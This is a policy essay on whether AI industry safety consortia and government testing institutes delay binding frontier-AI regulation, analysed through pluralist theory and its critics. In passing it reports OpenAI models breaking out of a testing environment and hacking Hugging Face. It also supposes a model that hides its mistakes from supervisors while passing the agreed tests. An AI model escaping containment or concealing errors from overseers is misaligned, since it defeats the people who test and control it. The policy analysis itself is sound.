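# Do industry safety consortia and shared testing bodies stall binding AI regulation?

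## What the industry bodies are, and what counts as binding regulation

An AI safety consortium is a standing body through which competing developers of artificial intelligence agree on safety practices, share information or fund research. A shared testing body is a public or private organisation that tests several developers' models by common methods. Since 2023 the largest developers have founded or joined several such bodies, most of them concerned with "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems available at the time. Over the same period legislatures have debated binding regulation, meaning rules that a state can enforce with penalties even against a developer that never agreed to them. Some observers think the voluntary bodies delay such regulation, others think they help bring it about, and a third group expects the law to suit the firms already taking part.

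In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three direct competitors, were planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and the approaching November midterm elections did not speed things up. In July, the Los Angeles Times had noted the lack of any meaningful federal legislation in *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders told an audience in Washington that "we need binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", as CNA reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026). His remark assumes that binding rules and voluntary standards are alternatives, which is the point in dispute.

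### The existing bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is the main consortium that the developers run themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its site lists an AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, a programme for sharing information between members, and workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security, and on "frontier frameworks". In these frameworks, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Forum publishes guidance on how to write and apply them, but it has no legal power over members that disregard the guidance or companies that have not joined.

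The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In February 2024 the department added the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, in which more than 200 companies, universities and civil-society groups were to help write guidelines for testing and risk management. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Center continued testing models, but it is unconfirmed whether the consortium still does any work of its own.

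Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It grew out of a government taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models from several companies, most of them American.

| Body | Founded | Members | Funding | What it does | What it can compel |
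|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | Member companies; some philanthropic money in the AI Safety Fund | Guidance, information-sharing, research grants | Nothing |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | February 2024 | Over 200 companies, universities and civil-society groups at launch | Run by NIST; members contribute expertise | Guidelines for testing and risk management; present status unconfirmed | Nothing |
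| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Late 2023, under its present name since June 2025 | None: a government office | US federal budget | Tests models under agreements with developers | Nothing: access depends on consent |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023, under its present name since February 2025 | None: a government office | UK government | Tests models and researches safeguards | Nothing: access depends on consent |

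The last column is the same for all four bodies, even though two of them are arms of a state. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists what such institutes contribute, namely their own technical expertise, the ability to convene others, and the standing of a government institution. The list does not include legal power over developers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), write that in practice the company decides whether to give testers access, imposes a non-disclosure agreement, and decides again at the next release. Under these terms, a tester that finds a model dangerous can tell the developer and the government, but it cannot stop the release and has no right to see the next model.

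Government testers differ from the Forum in who pays them and whom they answer to. The companies whose models CAISI examines do not pay its officials. This matters for how credible the results are, but it does not solve the problem of developers declining to take part.

In the summer of 2026, though, consent in the United States was not entirely free. The government had pressed developers to hand over models a month before release, and the White House had temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed wide releases under pressure from the administration. A developer that refused to work with the government's testers was therefore taking a risk, though no law on testing defined it. The export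 ban was binding on Anthropic, but it covered only particular models and gave other developers no standing rule that they could read in advance and comply with. Demis Hassabis, whose company was in talks with the government over its own newest models, told the newspaper that this ad hoc approach was not very sustainable in the longer term.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was its chief executive when he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. In it, he proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. Industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale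 testing needs scarce staff and a great deal of computing power.

The body would set thresholds on a set of benchmarks, and any model that met them would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of where it was made or whether its developer had released it openly. Models below the thresholds, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. At first, developers would volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in cyber attack and biology and for signs of deception. In a second stage, once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis added that the arrangement could be tightened if necessary, up to a coordinated slowdown among the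 leading laboratories.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body at work within months, ideally "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He did not set a date for the second stage or say who would judge whether the testing had proved itself. That condition could be hard to meet. Nguyen and colleagues point out that frontier assessment is not a settled science: benchmarks saturate, results carry unreported uncertainty, and a certificate issued at one moment is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing. A voluntary stage that lasts until the tests are robust could therefore last a long time, even if everyone acts in good faith.

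Nguyen and colleagues write that, three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Hong Kong news service etnet reports in *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) that the three companies also held their own working-group meetings from July.

The government's half of the plan then stalled. The fullest account is Li's Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026). Li says the White House had considered a public-private AI regulator and had drafted an executive order. Li attributes the halt to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, drawing on the same report,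 says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations can be true, since Huang informally advises President Trump. Li adds that the White House afterwards told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* (2026) reports that the three companies were in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he would welcome a federal framework but that the main laboratories had to set up a standards body even without Washington's backing, etnet reported. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to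 The Straits Times's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information published a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a target date of late 2026 or early 2027.

According to Li, the Authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety incidents, spell out what the laboratories' existing voluntary commitments require in practice, and accredit outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to the tests that CAISI already runs, because they thought CAISI might lack the resources to test increasingly complex models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) also mentions industry insiders who doubt that CAISI has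 enough expertise or money. The doubt may be well founded, but it comes partly from people who are designing an alternative, and Congress could fix a shortage of public money.

Membership was also undecided. Li reports that the planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most open-source developers, though a model that crossed the thresholds might be included later. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to answer for its own products. Meta had earlier joined the Frontier Model Forum, which suggests that membership there requires little of a company. The candidates discussed for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. ETV Bharat says that the companies had already approached both,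 while Li says only that nobody had formally contacted some of the people on the list.

The reported plan lacks the government backing that FINRA has, a federal agency and a statute that prevent stockbrokers from ignoring it. In July, Hassabis had asked for federal oversight and for a second stage in which passing the tests would be required to enter the US market. The plan that The Information described in September has no overseer, and Stan notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. One person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum told the reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, which may solve nothing.

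OpenAI has confirmed the talks and where the idea came from. The name, functions, candidates, draft order and launch date all come from unnamed people who spoke to one publication, and Stan says that her own outlet, The Next Web, had not verified them. A news aggregator has since stated that the Authority formally launched in October 2026. No known announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic confirms this, and an October launch would be earlier than the earliest date in the original report. Until the launch is confirmed, the Authority should be considered a plan.

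### From pledge to statute

A four-step scale describes these arrangements better than the common split into "voluntary" and "mandatory", which hides most of what is interesting about them. A body's place on the scale depends on what happens to a developer that breaks the rule or never accepted it.

Voluntary pledges are the least binding. A company announces what it will do and judges for itself whether it has done it. The Frontier Model Forum and its published guidance belong in this category, as does what remains of the US consortium. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched with AI executives at Buckingham Palace in December 2026, are a purer example. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they are not meant to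 shape a future system of regulation.

An audited pledge adds a check by an outsider. The clearest example is the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for external auditors but, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* (2026), contains no penalties and names no supervising agency. The signatories promised to hire the auditors by the end of December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik International, a Russian state outlet quoting the White House. The Standards Authority, as reported, would also belong in this category. It would define what a promise means and accredit the people who check it, but a company could still withdraw. CAISI and the UK institute fit less neatly because they examine models rather than a company's conduct, but they belong beside the audited pledge because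 an outsider does the checking and the developer can end the arrangement.

Supervised self-regulation goes much further. An industry body still writes the rules and employs the inspectors, but a government agency approves the rules, and firms must submit to them to stay in the industry. This is the strong form of a self-regulatory organisation, and no AI body has reached it. Hassabis's July proposal would have created a body of this kind in its second stage. The draft executive order may have been meant to move in that direction, though its text is not public.

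The most binding form of regulation is a statute with penalties, under which the government sets duties and punishes breaches. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, is a state-level example. At the federal level, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a regulator set binding safety standards that can never fall below a level already reached. If the standards in force proved inadequate against a threat, the government could intervene under an emergency power, subject to prompt court review.

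Binding regulation, as defined at the start, begins at the third step, and only when the state gives the industry body's rules legal force. The steps below that depend on the developer's agreement. An audit can make a broken promise embarrassing, which matters to a company with customers and investors, but it has the least effect on a developer that made no promise.

### Disclosure duties and structural reform

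The scale measures how firmly a rule binds, not what it governs, and a statute with heavy penalties may require very little. Most of the duties that industry bodies work on concern disclosure and audit, such as publishing a safety framework, reporting serious incidents, and letting an outsider check that the company follows its own procedures. Structural reform is law that changes who decides whether a model is built or released. Two forms of it are licensing and government approval before release.

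Suppose a developer's tests show that its finished model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Under a disclosure and audit law, the company would have to report the finding, and an auditor might confirm that it had followed its framework. If the framework allowed release with certain safeguards, the company could lawfully release the model even if the regulator thought the safeguards too weak. Under a licensing law, the company would need permission, and the regulator could refuse. The company may well make the same decision under either law, but the laws differ in who decides when the company and the regulator disagree.

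The developers disagree about which of these they want. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei favours a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day. It contrasts this with Hassabis's proposal, which would start as voluntary, and Altman's idea of an international forum led by the United States. In June OpenAI had offered Congress a plan closer to disclosure rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan would write recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law, then stop the states from legislating on the matter, and strengthen CAISI. These state laws deal mainly with published frameworks, incident reports and audits.

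Hassabis's second stage is hard to classify. It would require a model to pass a test before anyone could deploy it in the United States. That counts as structural reform, because the developer would no longer make the final decision on deployment. But developers would provide most of the funding for the body that did. Whether control would really shift depends on who appoints the board and who writes the tests, and Hassabis left much of that open.

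An industry body could plausibly let disclosure duties become law while blocking structural reform. The Standards Authority would produce things like a common format for incident reports or a list of accredited auditors, and a legislature could copy either into law with little change for companies that already comply. A licensing regime would override decisions that those companies now make for themselves. Lawmakers who had passed disclosure duties might then consider the problem solved. The number of AI laws would rise steadily even though companies kept the same power to decide, so the passage of a law cannot settle whether an industry body obstructed regulation.

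### Three meanings of "stall"

The charge that industry bodies "stall" regulation runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The strongest claim against industry bodies is that they prevent a law that would otherwise have passed. Supporting it requires a bill that had real prospects and failed, and some reason to think legislators gave up because the voluntary arrangement seemed sufficient. Bills fail for many reasons, and most bills in Congress would have failed anyway, so the presence of a consortium and the absence of a law is very weak evidence that one caused the other.

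A more modest charge is delay, meaning that the law passes later than it otherwise would because officials wait to see what the industry produces. The evidence for this is in dates and in what officials said they were waiting for. A two-year delay might be harmless in a slow-moving industry, but it would matter more in AI, where Hassabis himself argues that progress is outrunning anyone's understanding of the technology.

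Industry efforts can also weaken a law without delaying it, by lowering penalties, narrowing coverage or replacing a requirement for approval with one for disclosure. Comparing successive drafts can reveal these changes. Federal preemption, the rule by which a US federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, can also weaken regulation. OpenAI's June plan would carry existing state duties into federal law, so it might weaken nothing on the day it took effect. But it would block any stricter laws the states would have passed afterwards, and nobody can observe what those would have been.

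Forestalling is the usual name for voluntary action by firms that makes a law less likely or weaker. Delay needs separate attention, because a delayed law may end up as strong as the one first proposed, or stronger if an accident happens in the meantime.

The draft executive order shows why the distinctions matter. In the reported sequence, the order stalled before the three companies turned to a body without government oversight, so the Standards Authority cannot have stopped it. The opposition Li describes came from Meta and Nvidia, neither of which was among the planners. The consortium's role is therefore better described as delay than prevention, at least from when the White House told the three companies to settle standards among themselves first. On this account, the government chose to make further action wait for an agreement between competitors, for which nobody is known to have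 set a deadline.

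## The case that accommodation among developers blocks reform

The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first, which made a bargain between competitors the opening stage of federal policy. In accommodation, organised groups settle their differences by bargaining, so that each keeps most of what it has. For a couple of decades after the Second World War, many American political scientists thought that most public policy was made this way and that the country was on the whole better for it. Their critics answered that such bargains protect the groups from everyone else. The charge that AI industry bodies hold off regulation is a version of this criticism.

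### Why pluralists trusted bargaining

Pluralism is the theory that policy results from competition and bargaining among many organised groups, none of which dominates every issue. Its best-known statement is David Truman's *The Governmental Process* (1951). Truman defined an interest group as people who share an attitude and make claims on other groups because of it, such as steelmakers who want a tariff or parents who want a safer road outside a school. He called a group that makes its claims through a government institution a political interest group.

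Truman knew that rich and well-organised groups had advantages, but he gave two reasons why they would not take everything. First, most people belong to several groups at once, so a union leader whose demands offend his members as taxpayers or churchgoers will lose some of them. Second, any attitude that people share could become the basis of an organisation if somebody violated it badly enough, and politicians and lobbyists who understand this hold back in advance. Truman called these widely shared but unorganised interests "potential groups" and compared them to a balance wheel, which keeps a machine's motion even.

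*Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker 1983) describes how Truman expected interest groups to form. An economic or political change disturbs people's lives, they notice what they have in common, and if they care enough they form an association. That association disturbs other people, who also organise, until the system reaches a new equilibrium. Mancur Olson objected in 1965 that people with a common interest often fail to organise, because each would rather leave the effort to the others. Still, some of what happened in 2026 fits Truman's sequence. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By December new advocacy groups were pressing Congress to act, and one of them, Irreplaceable, had launched a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development, according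 to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

Truman, a pluralist, wrote in *Political Group Analysis*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, that it was an oversimplification to treat officials as referees who ratify whatever the groups decide, a view opponents often attributed to pluralists in general. He thought this happened only in extreme cases. His warning applies to AI. An account in which developers settle policy and the government merely signs it would leave out a good deal, since the White House has drafted orders, banned exports and summoned executives to lunch.

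Robert Dahl tested the theory on a single city. Other researchers had claimed that small elites ran American towns, based partly on asking local people who was powerful. Dahl thought a reputation for power was poor evidence of it. In *Who Governs?* (1961) he examined actual decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, in three fields: the rebuilding of the city centre, the public schools, and the choice of candidates for office. He recorded who proposed actions, who stopped them, and who got their way. With few exceptions, people with influence in one field had little in the others. Dahl found real inequality but described it as dispersed, because a group short of money might have votes, expertise or time. He also found that most citizens used only a small part of the influence open to them. When a builder planned metal houses in one working-class district, residents who had taken little part in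 politics organised against him and won, and their association then faded.

In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), Charles Lindblom explained how many separate bargains could add up to a sensible policy, through a process he called partisan mutual adjustment. The participants are partisan because each pursues its own aims and assumes no common purpose. With nobody coordinating them, they adjust to one another by negotiating, trading favours, anticipating objections or working around what others have already done. Lindblom argued that the result could still be better coordinated than a central plan, because no planner can consider every relevant value, whereas in a free society most important interests have somebody watching over them. Policy made this way also tends to change in small steps, so mistakes tend to be small enough to correct.

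Pluralists expected the system to be stable because a group that lost on one issue could hope to win on the next, and so had a reason to keep taking part. The textbook chapter *Pluralism and its Critics* notes that they accepted that much of the electorate was apathetic and that single citizens had little direct influence. They denied that power therefore collected in one place, because it had many sources and so many centres. They considered the system fair in the more modest sense that an active group could get a hearing somewhere, and that the silent majority could become active if pushed too far.

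A pluralist would probably not be alarmed by the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Three rivals are bargaining, Meta and Nvidia oppose them, states are legislating, and senators are holding rallies. Smaller developers are also speaking up. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that the dispute is over who writes the guardrails and "who gets to participate", CNA reported. If the Authority turned out to be a sham, other groups would have every reason to say so and ask for a law.

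### What the critics of pluralism saw

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider found that business bodies made up most of the organised groups that lobbied in Washington, which he called the pressure system. He estimated that about nine in ten Americans could not get into this system at all. Truman's potential groups did little to reassure him, because an interest that might organise one day has no representative while others are settling terms.

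Schattschneider also argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it. The side that is winning in private wants to keep the dispute private, while the losing side wants to draw more people in. Moving a dispute from Congress to a committee of developers reduces the number of people involved, whatever the committee intends. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar charge about trade deals in July 2026. *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports her view that AI companies were turning contested regulatory questions into trade concessions, which receive far less public scrutiny than a bill.

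Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized Dahl's method in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) because he had studied only issues on which somebody made a decision. They argued that power has a second face, which a person or group exercises by shaping values and institutions so that only issues fairly harmless to them come up for public discussion. They called the result a nondecision. A researcher who counts victories in open contests will miss nondecisions, because no contest takes place.

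The idea could apply to AI even if legislatures paid close attention to the technology. Lawmakers could debate incident reports and published safety frameworks every week, and developers could even lose some of the votes, without lawmakers ever voting on who decides on release. Disclosure duties would be the comparatively harmless issue, and structural reform such as licensing would be the nondecision.

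Theodore Lowi's *The End of Liberalism* (1969) criticizes a practice in American government that he called interest-group liberalism. Congress identifies a problem, passes a statute with vague aims, and leaves an agency to work out the substance with the groups most affected. Lowi denied that such a statute was law in any useful sense, since it did not specify in advance what anyone must do. In his view, it only opened another round of bargaining, in which the groups gained public authority and the legislature lost the habit of setting rules. He wanted the courts to revive a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act's system of industry codes. Trade associations had drafted many of those codes, and the president had given them the force of law.

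These criticisms apply to different AI arrangements. Lowi objects to groups that exercise public power, which a standards body without government backing does not have. His objection would apply more to the second stage of Demis Hassabis's proposal, in which a largely industry-funded organisation would decide which models could enter the American market. Bachrach and Baratz give a reason to worry about the purely voluntary version, because it could keep the question of which models may enter the market from being raised.

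### Gary and East Chicago

Nondecisions are hard to study because a researcher has to show that something would have happened and that somebody's power prevented it. Matthew Crenson tried to show this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both with very dirty air. East Chicago adopted an air-pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not adopt one until 1962.

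U.S. Steel had founded Gary in 1906 and still dominated it, while East Chicago had several large companies, none of them as dominant. Crenson found no campaign by U.S. Steel against regulation during the years of delay. Its executives tended to agree with local activists that the air was terrible and then do nothing for or against regulation. One activist told Crenson that an open fight might at least have led somewhere. Officials knew how much the city depended on the mill without being threatened. Crenson then checked the pattern using interviews with leaders in about fifty cities, and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a strong reputation for power.

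The comparison between Gary and East Chicago is much better evidence than the absence of a law alone, because East Chicago gives a reasonable picture of what Gary might have done. The thirteen-year gap between the two cities could still have other causes, and the wider survey only partly resolves that doubt. A pluralist could also say that people in Gary knew about the smoke and preferred to protect their jobs.

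The case of U.S. Steel in Gary is an imperfect model for AI. U.S. Steel kept quiet, whereas the heads of AI companies constantly talk about the dangers of their products. The company also didn't offer Gary a voluntary programme that could replace an ordinance. Crenson's evidence therefore supports the claim that a dominant industry can keep a reform off the agenda, but it doesn't show whether a joint safety body helps an industry do so.

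The case fits fairly well in one respect. If several firms with separate interests are worse at keeping an issue quiet than a single dominant firm, then a body that settles differences between firms moves an industry from East Chicago's position towards Gary's. How far it moves depends largely on how completely the developers have settled those differences.

### The argument in steps

Applied to the AI industry, the critics' case comes to five premises:

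1. Pressure for a law on frontier AI rises, usually after an accident or a striking advance.
2. The leading developers, who disagree about what a law should contain, settle their differences in a joint body.
3. The body gives lawmakers and the public a visible answer when they ask what anyone is doing about the danger.
4. Effort moves to running the body, and structural reform leaves the agenda.
5. The body constrains developers less than the law that it displaced.

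The conclusion is that developers keep the final decision on release, which they would otherwise have lost. This follows only if every premise holds. If structural reform stays on the agenda, for example, the body may be weak without having displaced anything.

Polls and the timing of new bills offer evidence that pressure for reform is rising. An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to WPXI's report. Days after the disclosure about Hugging Face, two members of the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

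A text in which rivals gave up demands they had made separately would be evidence of a settlement, and the White House accord of 29 September comes close. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had insisted that safety was each company's own responsibility. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company. The accord includes both positions, declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026) and adding an external auditor. It omits the federal power to block a release, which Amodei also favours. That looks like accommodation as the pluralists described it, but President Trump was a party to the document and had said that he would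 not limit the technology, so the companies are not solely responsible for what it leaves out.

Showing that the body gives officials an answer to calls for a law requires records of officials citing it when asked for one, preferably officials who were undecided before the body existed. Changes to the agenda show up in committee calendars, the contents of successive drafts, and how advocacy groups spend their staff time. Showing that the body is weaker than the law requires comparing it with an actual bill.

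The accord looks much weaker beside some bills than others. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would require federal approval before the release of any advanced model and a federal charter for companies that build such models. Breaking its ban on superintelligence would carry a prison term of up to 20 years. Any voluntary body looks weak next to that. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, is a fairer comparison. Like the accord, it would require independent audits, but it would also let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk, which the accord does not. Still, the accord's existence did not end the effort to pass the bill. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, released a revised version in November.

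### How a joint body could displace a law

#### Relief of public pressure

Legislators have little time, and they spend it on problems that their voters think nobody is handling. A joint body with a known name and a respected chief executive makes voters think somebody is handling the problem, even if the body has not yet done anything. A member of Congress who would rather avoid the subject can cite it as a reason not to act.

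Trump used the accord in roughly this way. After his lunch with the executives, he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation automatically. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the accord may quell some of the concerns behind calls for further regulation, partly because a federal agency could punish companies that break a public promise. Cato counts this as a benefit. Although this is only a forecast, it is useful evidence because Cato supports the accord and has no reason to accuse the companies of anything.

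The order of events weakens the case that the accord changed minds in Congress. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was saying in mid-September that companies and not Congress should police safety, citing competition with China. The accord came two weeks later, so it cannot have caused his view, though it may have made the view easier to defend. September's poll cannot show how public opinion changed after the lunch. Researchers have run experiments in other industries on whether voluntary programmes reduce support for a law, and those are better evidence about this mechanism than politicians' statements.

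#### Control over which tests count

Suppose a standards body adopts tests of whether a model can hack or help with biological weapons. A developer whose model passes can announce that it has met the industry's safety standard, even if the model tends to hide its mistakes from the people supervising it and no agreed test checks for that. Lawmakers who rely on the results may not learn that there is anything to regulate. Whoever picks the tests therefore influences which dangers become public issues, the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described.

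Developers already have some of this influence over the government's own testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for federal officials to review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the detailed framework in late July and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The administration announced in early August that it had finished the framework but did not disclose its contents, and five Democratic senators wrote to ask for details. A White House official told Politico that many more companies than those three were taking part.

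Asking developers to comment on a technical draft is sensible, since they know more about their models than anyone else. Keeping the draft and the edits secret is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell whether the companies corrected errors or removed tests they expected to fail. The accord also lets companies shape how they are examined. According to the National Law Review, it sets no technical standard for what an auditor must examine, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Each company also chooses its own auditor.

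#### Waiting until the standards are ready

A law that requires a model to pass a test needs a test that works. This gives legislators a legitimate reason to wait for the experts, most of whom work for developers or depend on them for access. Those experts then have some influence over how long the wait lasts. No one has to oppose the law to delay it, because they can truthfully say that the science is immature.

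Hassabis's mandatory stage risks stalling binding regulation because it waits on proof that the testing works. At the start, a sincere precondition looks the same as a stalling tactic. The difference becomes clear later if the precondition has a deadline, a named party who decides whether it has been met, and a default that applies when the deadline passes. A rule that approval becomes compulsory in two years unless Congress votes otherwise would put the burden of securing a delay on those who want one, whereas an open-ended promise to move on when the tests are good enough leaves the public with the burden of pressing for the change.

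Governments can also commit to a law before settling the technical details. In November 2026 Australia announced that it would legislate mandatory security controls, independent evaluation and incident reporting for frontier developers, with a new regulator and significant penalties. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had not yet fixed the thresholds or definitions and would consult on them. Unfinished standards did not prevent the decision to legislate, though Australia has only announced the law so far and it may not turn out to be a good one.

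#### Absorption of critics

A joint body most needs the people who know enough to criticise a developer's safety work. The sociologist Philip Selznick used the term cooptation for an organisation's practice of bringing potential opponents into its decision-making to avert a threat. Membership changes how critics spend their time. If an advocacy group with five employees sends two of them to a working group on the format of incident reports, it may win a better format, but it has fewer people left to argue for licensing. Its staff will also learn confidential information that they cannot use in public, and will get to know and often like the developers' representatives.

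Something like this may be happening to independent evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI turned in the autumn to small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, mostly nonprofits that test models and publicise bad behaviour. Nobody had settled who would pay them, how much they could see or whom they would report to. OpenAI had meanwhile fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with external assessors.

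The dispute over the dismissals may never be publicly resolved, and it proves little about the evaluators themselves. Whatever happened there, an evaluator that works inside a company depends on that company's permission to return. It also learns far more than it could from outside, and its reports could give legislators the evidence they need for a strict law. Absorption would block reform only if evaluators became less willing to support binding rules after they went in, and so far no one has shown that they have. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that works on outside auditing, supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer, according to the report carried by WPXI.

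### Who makes the charge

Critics made this case on the day in July 2023 when Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the first consortium, the Frontier Model Forum. They called it a way to avoid stronger government rules, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that regulation had to come from outside, from a government that represents the people, and that talk of machines taking over distracted from data theft, surveillance and insecure work. She was criticising the companies' focus on extreme risks more than the forum itself. That focus could keep other harms off the agenda even if Congress regulated extreme risks strictly.

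In 2026 national politicians took up the charge that academics had made. Sanders backed his call for binding international rules with his bill. Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" on the day of the White House accord. In early December, after a Senate hearing with Huang, she said his conduct showed why Congress has an obligation to pass laws. Representative Yvette Clarke's complaint about another closed-door meeting echoed Schattschneider's argument. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Action, a group that campaigns against data centres, compared the industry's self-regulation to using an arsonist as a firefighter.

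Most of these statements are claims that voluntary measures are inadequate, not that they prevent something better. A person can think the accord is worthless without thinking it has any effect on Congress. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, comes closer to the full argument in *Slippery slop*. She writes that the self-governance schemes Meta began around 2018 seemed in practice "more intended to forestall government scrutiny", and that jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of harm to children. She warns Washington against repeating this with AI. Her example is suggestive, but it concerns a single company's schemes, and she infers their purpose from what followed. The essay does not establish whether Congress would have regulated social media without them.

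Khan also rejects the assumption, shared by the companies and many of their critics, that AI developers operate in a legal vacuum. She argues that product liability, consumer protection and negligence law already apply, and judges have let several lawsuits against AI companies go forward. If she is right, an industry body could do harm by persuading enforcers to hold off, even if no new bill was expected. Warren likewise wrote in November that frontier models are not exempt from existing laws, and she asked Congress to do more.

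In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, the consumer group Public Citizen accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies of signing a joint warning about AI while fighting to weaken or block safeguards. If that is accurate, lobbying alone may explain a bill's fate quite well. Anyone blaming a consortium has to show that it did something lobbyists could not have done alone, such as persuading an undecided legislator that the problem was already being handled.

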